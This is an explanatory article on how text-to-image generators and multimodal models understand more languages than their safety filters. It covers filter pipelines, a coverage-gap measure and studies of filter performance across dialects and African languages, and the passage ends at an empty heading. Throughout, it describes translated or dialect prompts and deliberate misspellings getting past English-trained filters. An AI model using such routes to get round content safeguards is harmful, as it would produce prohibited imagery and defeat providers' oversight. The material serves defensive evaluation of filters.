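# When image generators and multimodal models understand more languages than their safety filters

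## What is the mismatch, and where in an image generator does it arise?

A text-to-image generator makes a picture from a written description, called the prompt. Some generators are standalone models, while others are part of a multimodal model, which handles both text and images and can also hold a conversation. The companies that run generators forbid certain kinds of pictures. Google Cloud, for example, prohibits sexually explicit material, hate speech and harassment, among other things. Companies enforce such rules with safety filters, which check the prompt before the image is made or check the image afterwards.

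An image generator and its safety filters do not always handle the same languages. The generator may produce the right picture from a prompt in some language, while the filter that checks the prompt first, trained mostly on English, does not block it. A request that the service refuses in English then goes through in the other language. Filters also refuse harmless requests because the language or dialect is unfamiliar, so speakers of a poorly covered language can get both less protection and worse service.

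### The route of one prompt

Microsoft's *Prompt transformation*, a documentation page for the company's hosted image service, uses the example prompt "Watercolor painting of the Seattle skyline". This example is convenient because no filter should block it.

In most systems, the prompt first goes through a filter. The simplest kind checks the user's words against a list of banned ones. The Seattle prompt matches nothing on the list, and neither would a Hindi sentence, whatever it meant, unless someone had added Hindi words. A more advanced filter is a safety classifier, a trained model that gives the sentence a score, and the service blocks anything above a threshold. Some services instead have a full language model compare the request with a written policy.

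A language model may also rewrite the prompt. In Microsoft's example, it expanded the six words into a paragraph, adding a setting sun, the Space Needle and a snow-covered Mount Rainier. Rewriting produces richer pictures and also serves a safety purpose, because the rewriter's instructions steer it away from public figures, trademarked characters and other disallowed content. After this step, the system works from the rewritten prompt instead of the user's own words. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), on the generator that Microsoft's service used until March 2026, warned that rewriting may alter a prompt's meaning.

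Next, the text encoder turns the text into an embedding, a long list of numbers that represents its content. Many generators use CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with their captions. The image model receives only these numbers. In the common diffusion design, it starts from random noise and removes a little at each step, while the embedding steers the result towards water, towers and washes of colour. Finally, an image filter examines the finished picture. OpenAI's filter for sexual imagery in DALL·E 3 combined CLIP's image encoder with a small scoring model. It took pixels as input, so the language of the prompt could not affect it directly.

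Even in English, a text filter's verdict on a prompt may not match the image it produces. OpenAI first labelled the image filter's training images by running a text filter over their prompts, but the labels were unreliable because prompts flagged as unsafe could still produce safe images.

Filters can sit at several points along this route. *Exposing the Guardrails* (Villa, Mirza and Pöpper, 2025) gives a general diagram with three filters on the text side, up to and including the embedding, and one after the image model. Current services use more than one. In OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a language model screens each request before generation, and a multimodal monitor checks all the text and images that go into the generator, then checks the picture before the user sees it.

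Not every rule is checked at every layer. In Google Cloud's list of filter codes for Gemini image generation, sexual content, hate and violence have codes for both the prompt and the image, while content that Google classes as dangerous, toxic or vulgar has codes for the prompt only. For those prompt-only categories, the list shows no image check that could catch what the prompt filter misses when it cannot process the language, although the model itself may still refuse.

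Some newer systems have fewer separate parts. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) described image generation as embedded natively in GPT-4o, so the same network processes the conversation and generates the image. This removes the hand-over to a separate text encoder, but it does not guarantee that the model's refusals extend to every language in which it can follow an image prompt.

### Why the parts read one sentence differently

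Each part learned from different data, for a different purpose. Text encoders and image models learn from very large collections of text and captioned pictures, and can pick up abilities in other languages without anyone intending it. The image model in *Lens* (2026), for example, learned mainly from English captions but also follows prompts in Chinese and French, though less reliably. A safety classifier needs correctly labeled examples of forbidden and harmless requests, which are scarcer. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which presents a multilingual filter, attributes the misses of English-only filters to a lack of harmful examples in other languages in their training data. An early version of HaloGuard had the opposite problem. Because its developers had translated only the harmful examples, the classifier learned to treat non-Latin script itself as a sign of danger, and even flagged a Chinese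 sentence about nice weather.

The best evidence that the parts diverge comes from a test within English. *Not Safe for All* (Kim, Choi and Kim, 2026) used a language model to rewrite 4,616 standard American English prompts in five other dialects, then ran every version through three text filters and an image generator, Stable Diffusion 1.4. Dialect affected the filters in opposite ways. A small open-source classifier wrongly flagged 15.6% of the harmless prompts in standard English and 43.8% of the same prompts in Chicano English. OpenAI's Moderation API, a general-purpose text filter, caught 30% of the forbidden prompts in standard English and up to 4.6 percentage points fewer in dialect.

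With all safeguards off, no dialect changed the images' average harm score by more than 1.89 points, on scales where 100 means harm was detected with certainty. The dialect prompts were machine-generated rather than written by speakers, and Stable Diffusion 1.4 is an old generator, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current products. Still, the results show fairly cleanly that rewording a prompt can change a filter's decision while barely changing the generator's output.

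Image generators do not always respond to meaning alone, so a translated prompt can produce a different picture from the English original even when the generator follows it. For *SoS*, Holtermann, Schneider and Lauscher (2026) had native speakers translate simple English prompts for pictures of people into 13 languages and gave all the versions to seven image models. If the models responded only to meaning, "a German person" would look much the same whether the prompt was in Finnish or Korean. In six of the seven models, the language of the prompt strongly shifted the pictures towards the culture associated with it in at least two languages, often as a stereotype. In the two models whose text encoders were examined layer by layer, this effect grew stronger in the upper layers.

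Product documentation shows that a mismatch can also arise because each part can have its own list of supported languages. Google's Imagen models support only English natively and rely on translation for other languages, according to Google Cloud's *Sprache des Text-Prompts festlegen*, a 2025 copy of its language settings page. A newer copy, *Set text prompt language*, lists ten settings, two of them for forms of Chinese. If a prompt is in any other language, the service passes it to the model word for word and returns no error code. The result then depends on what the model has learned of that language. Google does not state on the page which languages its safety filters handle, or whether they read the original prompt or the translation.

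### Measuring the gap

One can measure the mismatch in a given language with a set of forbidden requests written in that language. This requires knowing, for each request, whether the generator would produce the described picture without a filter and whether the filter would let the request through.

*Capability coverage* means the languages in which the generator turns a request into the right image, and how reliably it does so. In a single language, *c* is the share of forbidden requests that the generator renders correctly. *Filter coverage* means the languages in which the filter recognises a forbidden request, and how reliably it does so. In a single language, the miss rate, *m*, is the share of forbidden requests that the filter lets through. The *coverage gap* is the share of forbidden requests that the generator can render correctly and the filter lets through.

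The gap equals *c* × *m* only if the two events are independent, meaning that the filter misses the same share of requests whether or not the generator can draw them. That will often be false, because common words are easy for both the filter and the generator, and rare words are hard for both. The filter's misses then fall mostly on requests that the generator would have drawn badly anyway, so the gap is smaller than the product. The gap is larger than the product if the filter is weak where the generator is strong, for instance because the filter's training data left out a category of harm that is easy to draw. The gap is always between *c* + *m* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) and the smaller of *c* and *m*.

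All the numbers in this example are invented.

| Language | *c* | *m* | Gap if independent (*c* × *m*) | Possible range of the gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.045 | 0 to 0.05 |
| A mid-resource language | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.10 to 0.50 |
| A language the generator barely knows | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.045 | 0 to 0.05 |

English and the barely known language have equal gaps. In English the filter catches nearly everything, while in the barely known language the generator cannot carry out the request, so there is almost nothing to catch. The mid-resource language has a gap more than six times as large. This result does not depend on the independence assumption, since even the low end of its range is twice the high end of the other two. A test of the filter alone would have ranked the barely known language first for repair because of its miss rate of 0.90, but risk can be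 highest in languages that the generator already handles well and the filter does not.

The ranking also changes when the generator does. Suppose a new version raises *c* for the barely known language from 0.05 to 0.60 and the filter stays the same. The product rises from 0.045 to 0.54.

The calculation leaves out the false block rate, the share of harmless requests that a filter stops. A filter that blocked every prompt in a language would have a gap of zero for that language but be useless to its speakers. The calculation also leaves out the image filter, which may catch some of what the prompt filter misses.

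End-to-end tests measure all the layers together. OpenAI ran prompts designed to produce forbidden images through one of its two Images 2.5 models. Of these, 77.0% ended in a safe picture, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in an unsafe picture that no check stopped. OpenAI breaks the results down by type of harm but not by language. The overall rate of unsafe pictures could be this low even if the rate was much higher in a language that made up a small part of the test.

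### Mismatched generalization

The idea of a mismatch comes from work on chatbots. In *Jailbroken*, Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023) asked why safety-trained language models sometimes still do what they were trained to refuse. One explanation they gave was *mismatched generalization*, in which safety training fails to extend to a domain where the model has abilities. A model first learns from a large and varied body of text, but its safety training uses a much smaller and narrower one, so that training doesn't cover everything the model can do. Translation into other languages was one of several examples they gave.

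Wei and colleagues also saw that the failure depends on competence. GPT-4 could follow some unusual inputs that the weaker GPT-3.5 Turbo could not understand, and it followed them with fewer safeguards than usual. The weaker model was safe on those inputs only because it did not understand them, as with the barely known language in the table. They concluded that larger models would not solve the problem and might make it worse. They called for "safety-capability parity", meaning safety mechanisms as sophisticated as the model they protect, and warned that a less capable filter may not recognise what a stronger model understands.

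For an image generator, parity requires only that the filter have a low *m* wherever *c* is high. The filter does not need to be able to draw what a prompt describes.

The 2023 evidence was indirect, since Wei and colleagues could not inspect how the closed models had been trained, and those models are long out of date. Their explanation is still used, however. *OMNIGUARD* (Verma, Hines and colleagues, 2025) applies it to low-resource languages (those with little text available for training models) and to requests that arrive as images or sound. Villa and colleagues found gaps in the language coverage of DALL·E 3's safeguards. An image pipeline arguably leaves more room for the mismatch than a chatbot does, because the ability and the safeguard are often in separately trained models.

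### Languages, references and misspellings

A filter can miss a request in another language for reasons that have little to do with the language. Some hand gestures are friendly in one country and obscene in another. A filter might process every word of a plain English request for such a gesture and still not block it, because it lacks knowledge of the gesture, which translation would not supply. Villa and colleagues note that people across cultures and countries disagree about which images are harmful, which makes this kind of miss hard even to label. A rough way to distinguish a language failure from a gap in cultural knowledge is to give the filter a faithful English translation. If the filter then blocks the request, the language was the obstacle. Otherwise, it probably lacks the cultural knowledge needed to recognize the reference.

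A deliberately misspelt word is different again, because the filter covers the language and would recognise the normal spelling, but the user has altered the word to get past the filter. Someone who writes in their own language or dialect is not trying to evade the filter.

Filters also respond differently to dialect and misspelling, at least when the misspelling is random. Kim and colleagues added typing errors to their standard English prompts until the text encoder placed each one as far from the original as its dialect version. On harmless prompts, the errors changed the open-source classifier's false block rate by less than half a percentage point, while Chicano English changed it by 28 points. On forbidden prompts, the errors made the classifier catch fewer, while four of the five dialects made it catch more. If it had only been reacting to unfamiliar text, errors and dialect should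 have had about the same effect. A spelling corrector in front of this classifier would therefore have done very little for the people whose harmless prompts it was blocking. Misspellings chosen to deceive a filter may well have a different effect from random ones.

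## How do image generators come to understand languages they were not built for?

Because the image model receives only the text encoder's numbers, a generator's ability in Chinese or Hindi depends mainly on how its encoder handles those languages. If the encoder gives a Chinese sentence nearly the same numbers as its English translation, an image model trained only on English captions can draw what the sentence describes. Researchers call this cross-lingual transfer, which means that an ability learned in one language appears in another without training in that language. A developer can therefore add dozens of languages to a generator by changing only the encoder, without changing the prompt filter.

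### Encoders that learned mostly English

Early text-to-image models took their encoders from CLIP or from T5, a Google language model that learned from text alone. In *MuLan*, Xing, Zhong and colleagues (2025) describe both as English-centric. They gave two image models untranslated captions in 12 languages, and a multilingual model scored how well each picture matched its caption. Stable Diffusion 1.5, which uses CLIP, scored 39.6 in English, 34.2 in French and 26.6 in Chinese. PixArt-α, which uses T5, scored 39.0, 38.2 and 24.2. The scale has no fixed score for a wholly wrong picture, so the numbers are useful only for comparison. Scores fell much less from their English level in French than in Chinese, probably because French shares an alphabet and much vocabulary with English.

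Later models also used these encoders. According to Holtermann and colleagues, Stable Diffusion 3 and FLUX.1, both widely used open models, combine two CLIP encoders with T5.

### Why English captions can be enough

*Large Multilingual Models Pivot Zero-Shot Multimodal Learning Across Languages* (Hu, Yao and colleagues, 2023) presents the argument for transfer most clearly, using English as a "pivot" between pictures and Chinese. We write *f* for the encoder and *g* for the image model.

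1. Developers train *f* on text in both languages, with no pictures. If this goes well, a sentence and its translation get nearly the same representation: *f*(Chinese) ≈ *f*(English).
2. They freeze *f* and train *g* on pictures with English captions. Each training step takes a picture, adds random noise *ε* to make a noisy version *x*, and adjusts *g* to predict that noise from *x*, the encoded caption and the noise level *t*. Training drives down the average of ‖*g*(*x*, *f*(English), *t*) − *ε*‖².
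3. A user enters a Chinese prompt. The image model has never received *f*(Chinese), but it has received numbers very close to it, so *g*(*x*, *f*(Chinese), *t*) ≈ *g*(*x*, *f*(English), *t*). At each step it removes about the same noise as it would for the English prompt, and the two pictures come out much alike.

Close encodings lead to similar pictures only if a small change in the image model's input makes a small change in its output, and these differences don't build up over many denoising steps. Both conditions need to be tested by experiment.

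Hu and colleagues connected CPM-Bee, a Chinese–English language model, to Stable Diffusion's image decoder, and used English captions to train only the connecting layers. They measured image quality with Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a large set of generated images with real photographs (lower is better). The model scored 9.5 with English prompts and 10.9 with Chinese ones. A version trained only on Chinese captions did worse with Chinese prompts, scoring 15.1.

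English captions made a better Chinese generator than Chinese captions did. Hu and colleagues attribute this to the available data. Stable Diffusion had trained on more than two billion captioned pictures, whereas the largest public Chinese collection had 100 million, most of them with captions that did not match the picture. Adding Chinese captions after the English training helped only slightly when the mismatched ones were removed (10.7) and made results worse when they were left in (12.8).

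Fréchet Inception Distance is calculated over whole batches of pictures, so a low score does not show that each picture matches its prompt. The researchers also asked five people to choose the best of three models' pictures for each of 174 Chinese prompts. They chose the researchers' model more than 40% of the time, more often than either of its two rivals, which had trained on Chinese captions. The model is now outdated, but the argument is not specific to 2023 or to Chinese.

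### The encodings have to line up

An encoder can handle a language well and still not work as a pivot. Xing and colleagues showed this with MuLan, an adapter with fewer than 20 million parameters that connects a frozen multilingual encoder to a frozen image model. They trained the adapter only on English captions and tested it with eight encoders. Three of these, LLaMA 2, mT5 and XLM-R, had been trained on multilingual text without anything to align the languages with one another. With these three, the generator failed entirely on non-English prompts, because the adapter had learned only the part of the encoder's representation space that held English sentences, and sentences in other languages were elsewhere in that space.

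The researchers then trained XLM-R further on translated sentence pairs, so that a sentence's encoding matched that of its English translation. With this version the generator worked, scoring 34.7 on average for picture match in five non-English languages. This is the best evidence that alignment does the work, since the architecture was the same before and after. An encoder called InternVL-LLaMA did better still, at 37.8. It had learned from web pictures with captions in many languages, which pulls a French caption and a Korean one towards the same picture and hence towards each other. (Safeguards that rely on a model's internal representations need the same alignment.)

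Alignment also reduced the computing needed to add languages. AltDiffusion, a 2022 model, replaced Stable Diffusion's encoder with a multilingual one and then retrained the image model on multilingual captions. According to Xing and colleagues, this took at least 1,216 GPU-days (days of work for one graphics processor). MuLan's version for Stable Diffusion 1.5 took four GPU-days, or half a day on eight processors, with 17 million English captions. They report that MuLan works in more than 110 languages and with the modified versions of open models that hobbyists share. Neither method supplies the labelled examples that a safety classifier would need in those languages.

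How well MuLan works in those languages is less certain than the headline figures suggest. Its picture-match score was 39.57 in English and averaged 39.61 in other languages, but the scoring model, InternVL-LLaMA, was also MuLan's encoder. If it misread a prompt in some language, it could repeat the mistake when scoring the picture. In one of Xing and colleagues' other checks, GPT-4o judged whether pictures contained what the prompt described. The stronger MuLan model easily beat the untranslated originals, but it scored 0.88 in English and an average of 0.73 over 11 other languages.

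### General language models as encoders

More recent generators often take their encoder from a general-purpose language model. Sana, which NVIDIA and academic partners introduced in 2024, uses Gemma, a small open model from Google. Sana's developers trained it mainly on English captions but showed it following prompts in Chinese and even in emoji. The extra languages came from the encoder, much as French and Chinese did for *Lens*. Seedream 2.0, which ByteDance introduced in 2025 for Chinese and English, uses the company's own bilingual language model.

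This seems to conflict with the failure of LLaMA 2, which is also a general language model. CPM-Bee and Gemma may place translations closer together than LLaMA 2 does. The training may matter too, since Hu and colleagues drew on a collection of two billion captioned pictures, over a hundred times as many as MuLan's adapter was trained on. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a provider cannot tell from the list of languages in a language model's documentation which ones a generator built on it can understand.

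In multimodal models such as Janus and Bagel, the language model both reads the prompt and produces all or most of the picture, so it may be able to draw from prompts in any language it learned for conversation.

### Measuring what a generator understands

Saxon and Wang (2023), in *Multilingual Conceptual Coverage in Text-to-Image Models*, devised a test that needs nobody to look at the pictures. Their benchmark, CoCo-CroLa, takes a noun such as "dog", has the generator make *n* pictures from the English word and *n* from its translation, and compares every picture in one set with every picture in the other:

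cross-consistency = (1/*n*²) Σᵢ Σⱼ sim(*F*(*A*ᵢ), *F*(*B*ⱼ))

Here *A*ᵢ is a picture generated from the translated word, *B*ⱼ is one generated from the English word, and *F* turns a picture into a CLIP embedding. The function sim is cosine similarity, which is 1 when two embeddings point the same way. If both words produce pictures of dogs, the score is high.

Saxon and Wang tested nine models on 193 nouns in seven languages, with ten pictures per word. With scores multiplied by 100, Stable Diffusion 2 scored 76 when its English pictures were compared with one another. This is the practical ceiling, because ten pictures of dogs are never identical. The model scored 54 in Spanish and 34 in Chinese. AltDiffusion, which has a multilingual encoder, scored 59 in Spanish and 55 in Chinese, but only 38 in Hebrew, which was not among its training languages.

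All nine models are obsolete, but the method is still informative, partly because of how the models failed. Given the Hebrew word for "eye", DALL·E 2 repeatedly produced desert or Mediterranean scenery because it had learned to associate such scenery with Hebrew without understanding the word.

A weakness of cross-consistency is that it treats the English pictures as correct. DALL·E 2 drew a jumble that included toys and dogs for the English word "prince", so a good picture of a prince from another language would have scored badly. Saxon and Wang therefore added a second score that compares each picture with the English word. Their word lists also came from machine translation and covered only concrete nouns, whereas a forbidden request usually describes somebody doing something. In a small pilot with two elaborate prompts, models that could not draw a noun could not draw a scene containing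 it, but being able to draw every noun does not guarantee that a model gets the scene right. A noun test is therefore a rough guide at best to *c*, the share of forbidden requests that a generator can draw.

Holtermann and colleagues measured how strongly image generators respond to a prompt's language instead of its meaning. Their score is a picture's similarity to the average picture for the culture named in the prompt, minus its similarity to the average picture for the prompt's language. A negative score means the picture is closer to the language average. Only AltDiffusion had a positive average score (0.05), and even its scores were negative in Hindi, Amharic and Finnish, which it had not trained on. Trees appeared in more than 68% of one Stable Diffusion model's pictures for Finnish prompts, although every prompt asked for a person.

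In the same study, a vision model described the pictures that Kandinsky 2.1 made from harmless Chinese prompts such as "a photo of a German person", and about a quarter of the descriptions mentioned blood. A model that half understands a language can thus turn an innocent request into a disturbing picture, which no prompt filter could have predicted. The study's score is not a comprehension test, since a model may understand a prompt and still add stereotypes. All seven models date from before 2025.

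For current models the fullest comparison covers only two languages. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *UniGenBench++*, wrote 600 prompts in English and Chinese, each in a short and a long version, and had Gemini 2.5 Pro check every picture against a list of requirements. Its verdicts matched the majority of five human annotators 86% of the time. Of the 44 models they ran in all four settings, these six show the range (scores out of 100):

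| Model | English, short | Chinese, short | English, long | Chinese, long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-1.5 | 95.77 | 95.62 | 95.41 | 96.12 |
| Nano Banana Pro | 92.72 | 93.82 | 94.20 | 95.42 |
| Imagen-4.0-Ultra | 91.65 | 83.08 | 90.95 | 83.86 |
| Qwen-Image | 78.36 | 81.04 | 83.94 | 86.91 |
| Janus-Pro | 61.36 | 30.83 | 71.11 | 60.21 |
| UniWorld-V1 | 63.11 | 15.21 | 69.60 | 21.50 |

The top models now score almost the same in English and Chinese. Sixteen of the 44 models did better in Chinese than in English on short prompts. Among lower-scoring models, an English score is a poor guide to the Chinese one. Janus-Pro and UniWorld-V1 score nearly the same in English, yet one scores twice as high as the other on short Chinese prompts. Wang and colleagues ranked 35 models in both languages and found that the two rankings correlated at 0.75, with at least one model moving 20 places. Janus-Pro's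 Chinese score also nearly doubles when the prompt is longer, so a single figure for Chinese can mislead.

Evidence on languages with less training text is thinner. *Whose Values Are Generated?* (Lyu, Yao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the cultural values that pictures convey. The researchers had planned to use prompts in English, Chinese, Hindi and Thai, but in preliminary tests the open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) followed the Hindi and Thai prompts less reliably. For example, HiDream-O1 drew a married couple enjoying their leisure time when prompted in English and Chinese, but not in Hindi and Thai. The researchers give no failure rates. They dropped Hindi and Thai for the three open-weight models and kept all four languages for the three commercial systems: Nano Banana 2, GPT-Image-2 and MAI-Image-2.6-Flash.

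The commercial results are indirect evidence that these systems understand Hindi and Thai. On value scores that run from −1 to 1, switching from English changed their results by a median of 0.07 for Hindi and 0.08 for Thai, about the same as for Chinese (0.07). The changes would probably be larger if the systems couldn't understand Hindi or Thai. If that reading is right, the best commercial generators now understand languages that open ones of the same year do not, so their filters have the most languages to cover.

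### What generators do with forbidden requests when no filter is running

These tests all used harmless prompts, but Leng, Chu and colleagues (2026) used forbidden ones in *When Understanding Becomes a Risk*. The team, based mainly at CISPA, a German centre for security research, compared two diffusion models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large and its faster Turbo version, with five multimodal models: Bagel, Janus, Janus Pro, TokenFlow and VILA-U. They switched off every external safeguard, generated ten pictures per prompt, and had OpenAI's Moderation API label each picture as safe or unsafe. On a sample of 400 pictures, the API's labels agreed with those of two human annotators 89.2% of the time. A model's unsafe score for a prompt is the share of its ten pictures that the API labelled unsafe.

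The language test used 30 detailed prompts covering sexual, violent, disturbing, hateful and political content. Google Translate translated them, and bilingual experts corrected the Chinese. In English, Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large averaged 0.280, the Turbo version 0.200 and Janus Pro 0.613. In Chinese, both Stable Diffusion models scored zero, while Janus averaged 0.183, Janus Pro 0.197 and VILA-U 0.243.

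The diffusion models' zeros in Chinese are not evidence of safety, since their pictures were damaged or had nothing to do with the prompt. Damaged pictures had also made these models look safer in English. Leng and colleagues took 50 convoluted English prompts from an online forum and wrote a harmless version of each. Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large produced damaged pictures for 80.0% of the unsafe prompts and 75.5% of the harmless ones, while no multimodal model exceeded 5.5% on either set. Since the harmless prompts failed almost as often, the unsafe content did not cause the damage. The classifier labelled 99.4% of the damaged pictures from unsafe prompts as safe, so failures to understand the prompt were counted as safe behaviour.

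The experiment ran without a filter, so its results reflect *c*, not the miss rate, *m*. For the diffusion models, *c* was close to zero on these Chinese prompts, as it was for the barely known language in the earlier table, so a filter would have had almost nothing to miss. If Janus Pro had a filter that missed every Chinese request, about a fifth of the pictures from these prompts would be unsafe.

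The unsafe score is only a proxy for *c*. A picture can be unsafe without being the one requested, and a model may understand a prompt yet be unable to draw it because its training data contained few such pictures. TokenFlow, for example, cannot produce explicit imagery in any language. Thirty prompts is also a small sample. Janus Pro's unsafe score in Chinese was about a third of its English one, but on Wang and colleagues' long, harmless prompts, its Chinese score was 85% of its English one. The two tests differ in too many ways to support a firm conclusion, but a model may carry out forbidden requests in a language less well than its general command of that language suggests.

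Whether an image generator understands a language probably depends more on its text encoder than on whether it is a diffusion model or a multimodal one, the contrast Leng and colleagues use to present their result. The model that Hu and colleagues built uses diffusion and follows Chinese well, as do the diffusion models fitted with MuLan. Stable Diffusion 3.5 comes from a family that relies on CLIP and T5, and its encoder is more likely to be the reason for its unsafe scores of zero. With a well-aligned multilingual encoder, its unsafe score in Chinese would probably rise above zero.

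## Which languages do safety filters cover, and how well?

A prompt filter's language coverage depends on how the filter works and what its developers put into it, so a new text encoder does not improve that coverage.

### Keyword lists

A keyword filter matches spelling rather than meaning, so it covers only the languages and spellings that someone has added to its list. Translating a list of 500 English words into 50 languages would produce 25,000 entries, and a speaker of each language would have to check the translations.

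A list of banned words can miss many of their forms. A Finnish noun has about 30 forms (15 cases, singular and plural) before any possessive endings. Listing only the stem catches more of them, but a short stem also matches harmless words. Hindi speakers often type Hindi in Latin letters without a standard spelling, so one word may need several entries in two scripts. Written Chinese has no spaces between words, so the end of one harmless word and the start of the next can form a banned word. Words in different languages can also share a spelling. "Gift" is German for poison, so a list with that entry would block an English request for a picture of a birthday gift.

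A developer can, however, add a new slur to a list in minutes and know exactly what the entry will match, so some services keep lists as a supplement. Azure Content Moderator, an older Microsoft service, had a built-in list, and its AI classifiers supported only English. Its replacement, Azure AI Content Safety, has no built-in list and relies on trained models, according to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, but customers can add their own lists.

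### Why a classifier may work in a language nobody tuned it for

A safety classifier can benefit from the same cross-lingual transfer as an image generator. Developers usually start from a language model that has already read text in many languages, then train it further on labelled examples of forbidden and harmless requests. In simplified form, the base model turns a prompt into a list of numbers, *h*, and the classifier computes a score:

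*s* = *w* · *h* + *b*

The filter blocks the prompt if *s* is above a threshold. Suppose all the labelled examples were in English, so that *w* and *b* reflect only English. If the numbers for a Hindi prompt differ from those for its English translation by *d*, the score changes by *w* · *d*. The filter's decision changes only if this moves the score across the threshold. The filter can therefore still block a blatant request, which scores far above the threshold in English, even when the two languages are badly misaligned, but it may miss a borderline one. A provider that tests only a few blatant requests in a new language will probably overestimate how well its filter works in that language.

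ShieldGemma, a family of open filters from Google, receives the user's text with a written rule and answers whether the text breaks the rule. According to Google's *ShieldGemma model card*, the score is the probability of "Yes" relative to "No", *e*^*y* / (*e*^*y* + *e*^*n*), where *y* and *n* are the model's raw scores for the two words. This formula gives a number between 0 and 1 for text in any language, even one the model handles poorly, so a score near 0 or 1 is no evidence that the filter covers the language.

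### What providers state

When a provider says that its filter supports a language, it could mean that the base model was trained on text in that language, that the filter was trained on labelled examples in it, or that somebody tested the filter on it. Training the base model on a language only makes it possible for the filter's training in other languages to carry over. Labelled examples make good performance more likely. A test can show how often the filter is wrong, if the developers publish the result.

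The number of languages Microsoft gives for Azure AI Content Safety depends on what it is counting. In a blog post, Microsoft says the model was trained on more than 100 languages but is designed to support eight. On the product page, it lists the same eight as the languages in which it specifically trained and tested its models, and says the service can work in others. The figure of more than 100 probably describes the base model.

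Amazon's cloud division, AWS, offers a filter called Bedrock Guardrails in two tiers. AWS added support for French and Spanish in December 2024 (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails now supports additional languages*, 2024). Six months later, it introduced a Standard tier that supports up to 60 languages (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock Guardrails announces tiers for content filters and denied topics*, 2025).

| Filter | Languages | Provider's wording | Date |
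|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma | English | "available in English" | 2024 model |
| Azure AI Content Safety | English, German, Spanish, Japanese, French, Italian, Portuguese, Chinese | "specifically trained and tested" | Undated product page |
| Bedrock Guardrails, Classic tier | English, French, Spanish | "Optimized and supported" | French and Spanish since December 2024 |
| Bedrock Guardrails, Standard tier | Up to 60 | "Optimized and supported" or "Supported" | June 2025 |

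AWS's *Languages supported by Amazon Bedrock Guardrails* uses two labels for languages in Bedrock's Standard tier. Vietnamese, for example, is "Optimized and supported", while Welsh is only "Supported". AWS has presumably done more work on Vietnamese, but the table has no error rates, so a customer cannot tell from it how many forbidden requests the filter misses in either language.

### A multilingual generator with an English filter

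Sana, the NVIDIA image generator that uses Gemma as its text encoder, was listed as supporting more languages than its safety filter. In November 2024, the developers released versions fine-tuned for English, Chinese and emoji, according to the project's code page, NVlabs' *Sana* (2024). Users following the setup instructions on that page downloaded the generator along with ShieldGemma-2B, the smallest ShieldGemma model. Sana's online demo ran each prompt through ShieldGemma first and drew a red heart instead if the filter flagged the prompt.

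NVIDIA's licence for Sana required users to pass their input through ShieldGemma-2B to keep out sexually explicit, dangerous, hateful and harassing content. Someone who used Sana in Chinese and followed the licence was therefore screening Chinese prompts with a filter that Google offered for English.

Sana's text encoder is Gemma-2-2B-IT, and Google built the ShieldGemma safety filter on Gemma 2, so the filter's base model probably handles Chinese about as well as the encoder does. ShieldGemma may well catch many forbidden requests in Chinese through cross-lingual transfer, but nothing in its documentation justifies a provider relying on this.

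The licence requirement may no longer apply to at least one version of Sana, because NVIDIA's *Sana Model Card* for a smaller model now lists the permissive Apache 2.0 licence. NVlabs' *Model Zoo*, a list of available versions, still labels most Sana image models "Multi-Language".

### Measured losses in ten African languages

*UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tests how well filters work in languages that their developers mostly neglected. For the test, 155 experts in six African countries, including doctors, teachers, lawyers and religious leaders, wrote questions meant to provoke harmful answers on sensitive local subjects. For each question, GPT-5 wrote five to eight rules for how a chatbot should respond. Other language models then wrote two conversations, one in which the chatbot followed the rules and one in which it broke at least one.

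The researchers used Google Translate to translate the rules and conversations into the African languages, then discarded translations that scored below 70% on an automatic quality measure. This left 2,307 test items in ten languages, compared with 2,449 in English. They then had 15 models judge whether the chatbot had broken the rules. Eight were purpose-built filters, and seven were general-purpose language models.

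The scores are F1 scores, which combine precision and recall. Precision, *P*, is the share of flagged conversations that broke a rule. Recall, *R*, is the share of rule-breaking conversations that the filter flagged, or one minus the miss rate. F1 is 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*), multiplied here by 100.

| Filter | All in English | African-language conversation, English rules | All in African languages |
|---|---|---|---|
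| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50.2 | 44.5 | 37.6 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| DynaGuard 8B | 82.1 | 67.8 | 75.4 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
| Average of the eight | 71.3 | 55.1 | 51.8 |

The last three filters are designed to apply whatever rules a provider gives them. The other five have fixed categories of harm that may not match the test's local rules, which probably explains some of their low scores even in English. PolyGuard, trained for 17 languages, is the only filter that did no worse outside English. It was still less accurate in African languages than three filters that lost between 7 and 20 points, so the size of the drop is a poor way to choose a filter.

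Five of the eight filters score below 67 when the rules and the conversations are both in African languages. A filter that flagged every conversation would score 67 if half of them broke the rules, as the paired design suggests.

F1 also doesn't distinguish missed violations from false alarms. On the same assumption, the best filter's score of 78.3 could mean that it missed 36% of the rule-breaking conversations and flagged no harmless ones, or that it missed none and flagged more than half of the harmless ones.

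A filter's performance also depends on the language its rules are written in. Translating only the rules lowered the larger gpt-oss-safeguard's score by almost 30 points but raised DynaGuard's by more than seven. A provider therefore cannot assume that rules in the user's language will help, or that English rules are always safer.

The general-purpose models averaged 97.5 in English and 73.1 in African languages. Abdullahi and colleagues conclude that such models consistently outperform specialised filters, but in their own results the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard beat six of the seven general-purpose models when everything was in African languages.

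According to Abdullahi and colleagues, none of the 15 models had been trained on African-language pairs of rules and conversations, so their scores depend heavily on how well their other training transfers. The size of the losses is uncertain because the English and African-language items were not exactly the same, and translation errors may have made the African-language ones harder. Native speakers checked translations in only four languages, with one person reviewing 20 items in each. The filters judged chatbot conversations, which contain much more text than a typical image prompt.

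### The same rules in English and Farsi

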